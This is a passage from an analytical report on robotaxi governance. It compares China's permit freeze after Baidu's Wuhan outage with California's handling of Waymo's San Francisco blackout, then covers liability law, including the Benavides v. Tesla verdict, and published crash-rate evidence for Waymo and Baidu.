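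The police announced within hours that the cause was probably a system failure. Baidu gave no public explanation, though one passenger received an automated message about a "network issue" about half an hour into the stoppage, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Baidu offered the passenger two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost their connection to the company's servers.

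If Zhu was right, more remote staff would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars. China's limit of three driverless taxis per remote worker does little good in that case, though it looks safer in a blackout than Waymo's roughly 43 cars per assistant. The jobs also differ, since Waymo's assistants answer questions and don't watch particular cars.

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the authorities were investigating and would publish their conclusions and the changes Baidu made, FintecDaily reported. Baidu's service in the city stayed closed for four months. When it returned in early August, it covered three districts, mostly on quieter suburban roads, and users in one district struggled to get a car. By early September, neither the cause nor the list of changes was public.

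The closest thing to an explanation of the March failure was an update to Baidu's terms of service on 18 August, which listed network faults, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. Baidu did not say in the update whether it had fixed the problem that occurred in March.

### The permit freeze

The national response came to light on 29 April, when Bloomberg reported that China had suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Its sources were not authorised to speak publicly. Earlier that month, the industry ministry and two other agencies had called in officials from every city with robotaxis or trials and told local governments to review their own operations and monitor safety more closely. Reuters could not immediately confirm the freeze, and the ministries did not answer its questions. The exact date the freeze began is unclear.

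The freeze blocked new trials and expansion, but companies could keep running the cars they had. Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were operating normally. Their shares still fell by around 2% on the day of the report, compared with up to 3.9% for Baidu, whose cars had caused the problem.

Permits returned about twelve weeks after the report. Momenta announced its Shenzhen test licence on 21 July, and two days later *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations were in force again. The ministries do not seem to have published what the review found or what a company had to show before it could expand, so outsiders cannot tell whether permits returned because the industry had fixed a problem or because the government thought the pause had lasted long enough.

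The 2026 freeze was at least the second such pause, after the one in late 2024 that followed the Wuhan protests over jobs. The government may have had mixed motives, since the public was still worried about jobs. When a government doesn't give its reasons, companies cannot know whether better engineering would get the permits back sooner.

China does not freeze permits after every failure. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by Hello in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, trapped a pedestrian underneath it, according to FintecDaily. Hello stopped its service there, but no national freeze is known to have followed. The Wuhan stoppage led to a much wider response even though it hurt nobody. This may be because it was more visible, or because of fear that a hundred cars failing together could become a thousand.

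### What each response costs

If a blameless company plans to double its fleet every year, a three-month freeze leaves it with about 84% (2^(-0.25)) of the cars it would otherwise have had. The gap remains unless the company later grows faster than planned. Passengers also lose rides, and perhaps some safety if the cars drive better than people do.

The best argument for stopping everyone is that officials cannot know in the first weeks whether competitors have the same weakness. Waymo's queue and Baidu's suspected broken link could both occur at any company whose cars depend on distant staff or servers. However, the freeze was an odd remedy, because cars already on the road kept running and would have had the same weakness. It did limit how much worse a repeat could be. The order for cities to review their operations addressed existing cars more directly, but it relied on local governments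 that had courted the companies.

In California, each company had to respond only for its own cars. Waymo changed its software and staffing, while Zoox could put off such changes. Competitors could still learn from the blackout because the public record describes how the failure developed hour by hour and what Waymo changed, such as adding alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Engineers at Pony.ai and regulators in London, where Baidu began road tests in July, have no comparable account of the Wuhan failure unless officials have given them one privately.

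Nobody was required to act on the record, and much of it came from the company under scrutiny. It also came slowly. San Francisco's hearing took place ten weeks after the blackout, long after the cars had returned. Nothing regulators had done by the first days of January would have prevented the same queue from forming again.

Two cases are not enough to attribute all these differences to regime type. A power cut caused the San Francisco failure and an unexplained fault caused the one in Wuhan, and a company should probably take longer to return from a fault in its own systems. Baidu, rather than the government, may have been mainly responsible for the silence about the cause. California's restraint was also a choice, because the state had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 crash, and it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

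A centrally ordered halt can also leave a public record. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the United States did so two days later. American airlines could not fly it again until November 2020. By then, investigators and a congressional committee had published long reports on what went wrong, and the FAA also published its reasons for letting the aircraft return. The United States could ground the aircraft nationwide at once because aviation, unlike robotaxis, has a single national regulator, and Congress, the press and the courts still forced an explanation.

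## Who pays for harm

Suspending a company's permits costs it money but does not compensate the people its cars have hurt. Compensation depends on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, which also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. That reason is stronger in countries where victims are more likely to recover their losses.

### How liability affects spending on safety

Let p be the chance of an accident in a given year, H the harm it would do, and π the chance that the victims recover their losses from the company. The company then expects to pay

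π × p × H

a year. If it cares only about money, it will buy a precaution that costs less than the resulting fall in this sum.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 0.20 to 0.05. It prevents $1.5 million of expected harm a year (0.15 × $10 million), so it is worth having. If victims always recover damages (π = 1), the company saves $1.5 million in expected payouts and buys the precaution. If they recover half the time (π = 0.5), the company saves only $0.75 million and doesn't buy it. The company buys the precaution only if π is above two-thirds.

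Courts can make up for a low π by awarding more when victims win. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the victim's loss only when a company has a significant chance of escaping liability. The total should then be H/π. In the example with π = 0.5, the company would pay $20 million after half of its accidents, or an expected $10 million per accident. This is what it would pay if victims always recovered, so it would buy the precaution.

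Victims can also be compensated without the company paying. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and the law bars most suits for the same losses. Injured people there are very likely to be paid, but a careless company bears little of the cost, and its decision depends on its own chance of having to pay.

### National rules

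| Place | Who pays an injured pedestrian first | What the pedestrian must show | How the cost reaches the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Whoever a jury or settlement holds responsible | Usually negligence or a defective product | Lawsuits, sometimes with punitive damages |
| United Kingdom | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer's claim against it |
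| Germany | The car's owner, through an insurer | That the car caused the injury | The insurer's claim, or a product liability suit |
| EU, under a directive that applies from 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm, which courts can sometimes presume | Directly |
| China | An insurer up to a limit, then the driver, owner or operator | That the car caused the injury, though the pedestrian's own fault reduces the payment | A claim by whoever paid, or a product liability suit |

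### The Benavides verdict

Most American injury claims fall under tort law, which each state makes for itself. Juries decide many disputed cases and can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road, but McGee bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

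In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share at about $43 million, then added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million against Tesla. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

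Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and the court seems not to have ruled since.

Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about how much the company would owe if it loses its appeal. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say that the limit is a multiple of all the compensation, which would leave the full $243 million in place.

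Polinsky and Shavell's rule gives a rough way to judge these figures. The jury's total is about 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be right if victims made Tesla pay its share about 18% of the time (1/5.7). Tesla's lower figure is four times its share, which would be right if they made it pay 25% of the time. Nobody knows the true percentage, and the jurors were punishing Tesla rather than estimating that percentage.

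The case suggests it could be low, because the plaintiffs nearly went to trial without their best evidence. The car had sent Tesla a recording of what its cameras detected within moments of the crash, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. In October 2024 a hacker working for them found it on a copy of the car's computer, as Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. The hacker said he could not extract such data from a car that crashed today. In a separate fatal crash case, a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce documents about its testing, according to Bolado (2025), *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*.

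It also mattered that Benavides Leon was a bystander. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Robotaxi passengers should have a better chance of collecting damages, since they have no duty to watch the road and the company cannot blame a driver.

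Most cases never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla confidentially settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Such a settlement still encourages caution because it costs the company money, but later victims and regulators learn little from it.

When each victim loses only a little, hardly anyone will sue alone, so π is close to zero unless they can sue together. A breakdown like the one in Wuhan does this kind of damage, with many people each losing an hour or two. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a group over the company's self-driving technology, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

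### Britain, Germany and the European Union

British victims should find it easier than American ones to get compensation. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then reclaim the money from whoever was to blame, such as the manufacturer. The victim therefore does not have to prove that the software was faulty. That falls to the insurer, which has lawyers and brings many such claims. If insurers recovered only half of what they paid, the manufacturer would still face a π of 0.5, though buyers might avoid models that were expensive to insure.

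Under the 2024 Act, the company that takes legal responsibility for how a car drives answers mainly to the government, which will be able to fine it, order it to put harm right or withdraw the car's authorisation. These powers give the company a reason to be careful even when no insurer pursues it.

In Germany the owner of a car is liable for injuries it causes in use, even if nobody was careless. The owner's insurer pays, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. When Germany first legalised automated driving in 2017, it doubled the limit on this liability for cars in automated mode, to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries. A victim who wants more has to prove negligence or a defect. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet pays directly, while the maker of a privately owned car pays only if someone makes a claim against it.

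The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. If a claim is plausible but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Under these rules, the plaintiffs in the Benavides case might not have needed a hacker to obtain evidence. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so a company that often escapes liability will not pay extra when it loses.

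### China

Chinese law gives injured pedestrians a strong claim. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) per accident. If the pedestrian was not at fault, the car's side owes the rest, and even a blameless driver can owe up to 10%. Chinese courts hear very large numbers of ordinary traffic claims.

Shenzhen's 2022 regulations adapted this to self-driving cars. The driver pays if there is one. Otherwise the owner or operator pays, and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Beijing's regulations, in force since April 2025, are broadly similar. A victim can also sue the manufacturer directly, because China's Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products. The Code allows punitive damages if a producer knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone. Proving the defect is difficult because the company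 holds the data.

In June 2026, China's cabinet approved a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, according to MLex's *China cabinet approves Road Traffic Safety Law overhaul to spur autonomous driving* (2026). The legislature gave it a first reading in August, and Chinese bills often go through three. The revision would be China's first national law to deal with self-driving cars, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*.

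Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations committed while a car is driving itself. It avoids responsibility only if it proves that the automated function had nothing to do with the violation, according to the *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, which accompanies an English translation. The police could also take data from the car after a crash. These provisions would probably help victims indirectly, since Chinese courts rely heavily on police findings. But a violation leads to a fine, which is separate from compensation, and under the draft's chapter on self-driving cars, the general rules still determine who compensates the injured.

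Even if victims in China always receive compensation, the sums may be too small to change what companies do. Courts usually set compensation for a death at 20 times the average yearly disposable income of city residents. At the 2024 national average of 54,188 yuan, that is about 1.08 million yuan, or $150,000, although relatives can also claim other costs. American officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they weigh safety rules. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of a death by 15 percentage points would save a Chinese company about $22,500 a year in expected compensation, but would be worth about $2 million a year by the American measure. Most of a Chinese company's incentive to be careful therefore has to come from something other than compensation.

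### What takes the place of lawsuits

The most powerful substitute is the threat of losing a licence. If a regulator suspends the company after an accident with probability s, and suspension costs the company L, its expected cost per accident becomes

π × H + s × L

In the earlier example with π = 0.5, a 10% chance of a suspension that costs $50 million adds $5 million to the company's expected cost per accident. That brings the cost back to $10 million, so the company buys the precaution.

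Suspension can matter more than damages in the United States too. Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to $12 million to the woman its car dragged, far less than it lost when its permits were suspended. A suspension is a weaker incentive when it covers the whole industry, as in China in 2026, because careful companies lose as much as careless ones.

China sometimes disciplines officials as well as imposing such penalties. In 2018 regulators found that Changchun Changsheng, a vaccine maker, had falsified production records for a rabies vaccine. They revoked its production licence and fined it 9.1 billion yuan ($1.3 billion), and the party leadership punished dozens of officials, including a provincial vice-governor. Such punishment gives other officials a reason to press companies on safety or refuse permits for risky activities. It also gives them a reason to hide accidents, as the ceilings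 on accident deaths did, and π falls when victims cannot learn what happened to them.

Quick payment can raise the share of victims who get something while lowering what each receives. In 2008 milk powder contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, made about 300,000 Chinese infants ill and killed six. The dairy companies' compensation scheme paid families 200,000 yuan for a death, 30,000 for a severe illness and 2,000 for a milder one. Courts accepted few of the parents' suits, and Zhao Lianhai, a father who organised other families, was sentenced to prison. The state executed two people who had made or sold the tainted ingredients.

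After the 2011 train crash near Wenzhou, the railway authorities first offered families about 500,000 yuan for each death, with a bonus for signing quickly. They raised the offer to 915,000 yuan after a public outcry. The families' leverage came from publicity, which many victims of less dramatic accidents would not have.

American companies pay quickly too. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and the company settled with her relatives within two weeks. The difference is that an American family can refuse an offer and go to court. The Benavides family and Angulo told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement worth "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done.

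Apologies are common in Japan, a democracy where people sue much less often than in the United States. In August 2021 a self-driving Toyota bus hit a visually impaired athlete in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. Toyota's president apologised publicly the next day, and the company suspended the buses for several days and added staff before restarting them. An apology costs little and could lower π, because a victim who accepts it may be less likely to sue. In this case the suspension probably did more for safety than the apology. The example also suggests that private litigation can be weak in democracies as well as autocracies.

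### Whether lawsuits slow safer cars

Business groups argue that verdicts like Benavides will make cars more dangerous. The plaintiffs had said that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, used cameras to monitor drivers' attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) responded that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also cause collisions, because cars would sometimes brake for no reason. In the Chamber's view, if companies that add one safety feature have to pay damages for not adding more, they will stop adding them.

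The argument is reasonable for braking but weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check where drivers were looking. Both features also limit the misuse that lets a company blame the driver.

A more general argument against lawsuits is that a company pays for the people its cars kill but earns nothing for the deaths they prevent. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people on certain trips and robotaxis would kill 20. If victims' families get $50,000 on average from human drivers, many of whom have little insurance, and $10 million from a robotaxi company, total payments rise from $5 million to $200 million even though deaths fall by 80%.

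This cost is small when spread over the distance driven. The United States has about 1.25 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so 100 deaths correspond to roughly 8 billion miles. Over that distance, $200 million comes to 2.5 cents a mile, which passengers would hardly notice. At $243 million per death, however, the cost would be about 61 cents a mile, which could keep fares too high to replace many human drivers. The danger to safer cars therefore depends on whether awards as large as the Benavides verdict become normal, and so far they are rare.

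The economic evidence on liability is mixed. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher liability costs went with more research spending in American manufacturing, except where those costs were very high, when the relationship reversed. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) studied a 1994 American law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Accidents in these aircraft became about 14% less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Drivers could respond the same way with driver-assistance systems, which still need their attention, but robotaxi passengers cannot take more care.

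Polinsky and Shavell (2009), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubted that product liability is worth its cost for widely sold goods. They argued that companies already have reasons to make products safe, because customers avoid dangerous goods and regulators set standards, and that each dollar that reaches a victim costs at least another dollar in legal expenses. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the paper understated the benefits of product liability, and that people injured by a company's wrongdoing are entitled to hold it to account.

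Polinsky and Shavell's case against relying on lawsuits seems weaker for self-driving cars than for most products. Pedestrians are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere, though bad publicity may have some effect. American regulation is also thin, with no federal standard for how such cars must drive. Their case will get stronger as regulation gets stricter.

American politicians who agree with the companies can also lower π. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the Benavides verdict or cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

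### Whether clear rules came first

Robotaxis have mostly spread first in places without clear liability rules, although companies and officials often say that large-scale deployment requires them. *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes China's draft traffic law as necessary for large-scale deployment.

| Place | Law on who pays when a car drives itself | First paid driverless rides |
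|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | Ordinary state law | October 2020 |
| Wuhan | Ordinary traffic law | August 2022 |
| Beijing | City regulations, April 2025 | July 2023 |
| Germany | 2017, extended to Level 4 in 2021 | None by mid-2025 |
| United Kingdom | 2018 | None by mid-2025 |

Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that by August 2026 China had opened more than 57,000 kilometres of road to self-driving tests and demonstrations, and test cars had covered more than 220 million kilometres. The legislature was only then starting work on national rules. Shenzhen had clear liability rules in the month that Baidu opened its paid driverless service in Wuhan, yet Wuhan became the company's showcase. Australia, like Shenzhen, has put the law first. *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australia plans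 to make a company responsible for the safety of a self-driving car, but that the law has missed its 2026 date and ministers now expect limited deployment from 2027. Eight states and territories must change their traffic laws to fit.

Clear liability rules probably did not cause the delay in Britain or Germany, where vehicle approval and licensing were the bigger obstacles. Robotaxi companies could operate without special liability laws because one company usually owns the car and runs the software and the service, which leaves little doubt about whom to pursue for damages. Permit conditions also ensured that some money would be available for compensation. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, and China's 2021 testing rules require insurance or a guarantee of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per car.

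Liability is harder to settle for cars that people buy, because the owner, the manufacturer and the software supplier may all blame one another. Japan and Germany both set rules before these cars reached customers. Japan changed its law in 2020, and in 2021 Honda leased out the first 100 cars with a system that let the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. Germany passed its law in 2017, and Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system in 2022. China's draft may matter most for these cars, and Xinhua reports that the first ones in China have begun operating in designated areas.

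## Whether faster deployment has been less safe

Robotaxis mostly arrived first in places that had not yet decided who would pay for a crash. Determining whether those places also had more crashes requires knowing how many incidents each fleet had, how far it drove, what counted as an incident, what kind of roads it used, and what share of its incidents were recorded. At least one of these facts is missing for nearly every fleet.

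### What a fair comparison needs

The share of incidents that reaches the record, or reporting rate, is the easiest of these to overlook.

published crash rate = true crash rate × reporting rate

Suppose two fleets each have 2 crashes per million kilometres, but one reports all of them and the other reports 40%. Their published rates are 2 and 0.8, so the second fleet looks 2.5 times as safe. Even if it really had 4 crashes per million kilometres, it would publish 1.6 and still look safer than the first. Dividing by the reporting rate corrects the error, but someone has to measure that rate, and officials with a motive to hide crashes are unlikely to measure it.

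Comparing rates that count crashes differently can be just as misleading. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the company look about 1.8 times worse relative to human drivers than it is.

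*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million self-driving miles, close to the rate for human drivers of about two police-reported crashes per million miles. The two rates are hardly comparable, because the self-driving incidents include near misses and software faults from many places, while the miles come only from California.

### How much driving a claim about deaths needs

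Deaths are harder to hide than other harms, but they are also rare. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(-rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its death rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, used this kind of reasoning with the death rate for human drivers at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that autonomous vehicles match this rate takes 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles without a death. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, cited in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it takes about 224 million miles.

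At the fatality rate of human drivers, 275 million miles would result in three deaths on average, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would pass the test, by having no deaths, only 5% of the time. A fleet five times as safe would still fail 45% of the time.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. However, its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. Another vehicle ran into the Waymo in both, but the human death rate also includes such deaths. With two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, where n is the number of miles driven. That bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test its death rate separately.

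Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not prove safety before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Even a cautious government that lets robotaxis carry the public is therefore relying on indirect evidence about deaths, and learns more only once the cars are in service.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven enough miles to support firm conclusions about injuries. The table gives its rates through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

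| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. This correction increases Waymo's advantage, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

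Nearly half of the advantage comes at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 88 and 169. The difference is probably smaller there because a cautious car can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

The company chose the method, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published one in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes. Counting only such crashes, Waymo had 68% fewer than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 64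 of these crashes and would have needed about 200 to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to misjudge many reports to reverse the result.

The IIHS results vary more between cities than Waymo's do. IIHS found that Waymo was 76% better than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% better in San Francisco and 4% worse in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures probably differ partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and because Waymo's method gives more weight to crowded districts, where people crash more often.

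Insurance claims provide another check because they come from people seeking money from Waymo, not from the company's own reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, many with automatic braking, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

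These figures leave out freeways and do not adjust for the time of day. The human average used as the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would do better than it. The figures also exclude cases where a car delays an ambulance without touching anything, so they omit most of the harm from the San Francisco blackout.

They also cover only one company, Waymo. The IIHS data include 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a driver would have reported, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence about American robotaxis in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but that mix cannot show how often a fleet crashes.

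### What Chinese operators publish

Baidu's Apollo Go advertises more than 330 million kilometres "without a single major accident", but Baidu does not define a major accident or give the number of smaller ones. If the phrase means that nobody died, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the rate for American human drivers. The distance probably includes driving with a safety driver on board, since Baidu's driverless total in the second quarter of 2026 was 240 million kilometres.

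In slides about the service, Helen K. Pan puts its insurance claims 93% below a human benchmark. Swiss Re found a similar reduction for Waymo, but Pan does not explain the benchmark in the slides.

Baidu's most specific figure is one airbag deployment for every 10.1 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. itcanthink's *Baidu and the Global Competition for Robotaxis* compares this with a Waymo figure of 0.35 but notes that an exact comparison is difficult. Waymo's rate for airbags in any vehicle has since fallen to 0.29, so Baidu would still look nearly twice as safe. But if Baidu counts only the airbags in its own cars, the right comparison is Waymo's 0.05, and Baidu's rate is about three times as high. Even if both companies count airbags in any vehicle, their true rates would be equal if Baidu learned of only 55% of the airbag deployments in its crashes. Road speeds also differ,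 and airbags deploy less often in slow traffic.

No outside body seems to have published a check of these numbers. Baidu's insurers could confirm the claims figure, and the ministries could probably count the serious crashes, but neither has published anything like the IIHS study. Pony.ai and WeRide report their fleet sizes to investors but do not seem to publish crash rates comparable to Waymo's. It is therefore not yet known whether robotaxis hurt more people per kilometre in China than in the United States.

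### Deaths in older technologies

Airline crashes are among the hardest accidents to hide, because foreign passengers, manufacturers and insurers all find out. When a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, Chinese authorities confirmed the 132 deaths within days, but three years later they had not published a final report on the cause.

Wealth seems to matter a great deal to airline safety. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that passengers in developing countries faced 13 times the risk of death faced by passengers in rich countries, according to *Airline passengers in developing countries face 13 times crash risk as US* (2010). In the better-off developing countries, the risk was seven times that in rich countries.

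Barnett (2019) observed that in airline safety China "sharply outperformed" other countries at a similar stage of development, although its airlines had suffered a series of fatal crashes in the early 1990s. AFP (2024) reported that a 2024 study by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put China in the safest of three groups, along with Australia, Canada and Japan. Singapore and the UAE were in the second group, with India and Brazil. These groups do not match regime type well, and one crash can change a country's position a lot. For this reason, Barnett called statistical tests based on numbers of deaths "all but useless".

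Stability and competent regulation may matter more than elections. In *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety*, Faure and Cáceres Malachowski (2025) compared aviation accidents worldwide from 1996 to 2022 and found more where politics was unstable. A study described by Corvinus University found that airlines did better when based in countries with stricter regulation, more efficient courts and better aviation infrastructure. A well-run autocracy can have all of these.

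Countries had fewer road deaths and injury accidents as they became more democratic, according to *Road safety determinants* (Albalate and Yarygina, 2015). The study compared each of 138 countries with itself from 1975 to 2009, adjusting for income, road quality and the number of vehicles per kilometre of road. The improvement appeared about four years after a transition and was largest in the sixth year. Presidential democracies had more accidents than parliamentary ones, although the difference in deaths was unclear. Presidential systems usually have more veto points, so this result does not support the idea that extra vetoes make roads safer.

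Autocracies probably under-report road deaths, as China's police did, so the true gap with democracies is probably larger than the official one. *Democracy, governance, and road safety* (2021) found a similar pattern using the EIU's index, but cautions against reading it as cause and effect.

Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, used estimates of deaths by cause in 170 countries. These estimates do not depend on police counts alone. They measured democratic experience by adding up a country's V-Dem scores since 1900, with older years counting slightly less. Democratic experience explained about 18% of the variation in transport deaths within countries, compared with 7% for income. When they removed free and fair elections from the measure, the link was no longer statistically significant.

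This is some of the best evidence that elections reduce road deaths, but much of the effect that Bollyky and colleagues could trace came through government health spending. Better hospitals save people hit by any kind of car, so the finding is weak evidence about whether elected governments are better at licensing new kinds of car.

Road death rates also differ widely between rich democracies. The World Health Organization estimated that 12.4 people per 100,000 died on American roads in 2016, compared with 3.1 in Britain. Americans drive more, which explains part of the gap. The difference was even larger between two rich, centralised states, Singapore at 2.8 and the UAE at 18.1.

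Natural disasters make a cleaner test because governments don't control how many earthquakes they have. In "The Death Toll from Natural Disasters" (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. Rich countries tend to have both, so it is hard to separate the effects of wealth, democracy and institutions.

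Industrial accidents are the weakest evidence. Countries define work-related deaths so differently that Britain's safety regulator, HSE, had to develop a special method to compare Britain with its neighbours, which it describes in *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries*. Most studies that cover many countries address other questions. *Dying for Globalization?* linked major industrial accidents in 137 countries to openness to trade and investment. In *Does government ideology affect labour injuries?*, Caglayan, Chaudhry and Demir found more workplace injuries under right-wing heads of state and fewer under left-wing ones.

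China's coal mines show how far safety can change under one regime. About 7,000 miners died in 2002, or nearly 5 for every million tonnes of coal. In 2020 fewer than 300 died, or under 0.1 per million tonnes, while output had more than doubled. Officials had reasons to hide deaths, but concealment alone could explain the fall only if they hid about 98 of every 100 deaths in 2020. Over the same period, the country grew much richer and the government closed thousands of small, dangerous mines.

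### Speed itself

Almost all these studies compare regimes rather than speeds of deployment. A country with elections may have had safer roads without adopting cars any more slowly, so evidence on speed has to come from cases where the pace, or the rules that set it, differed.

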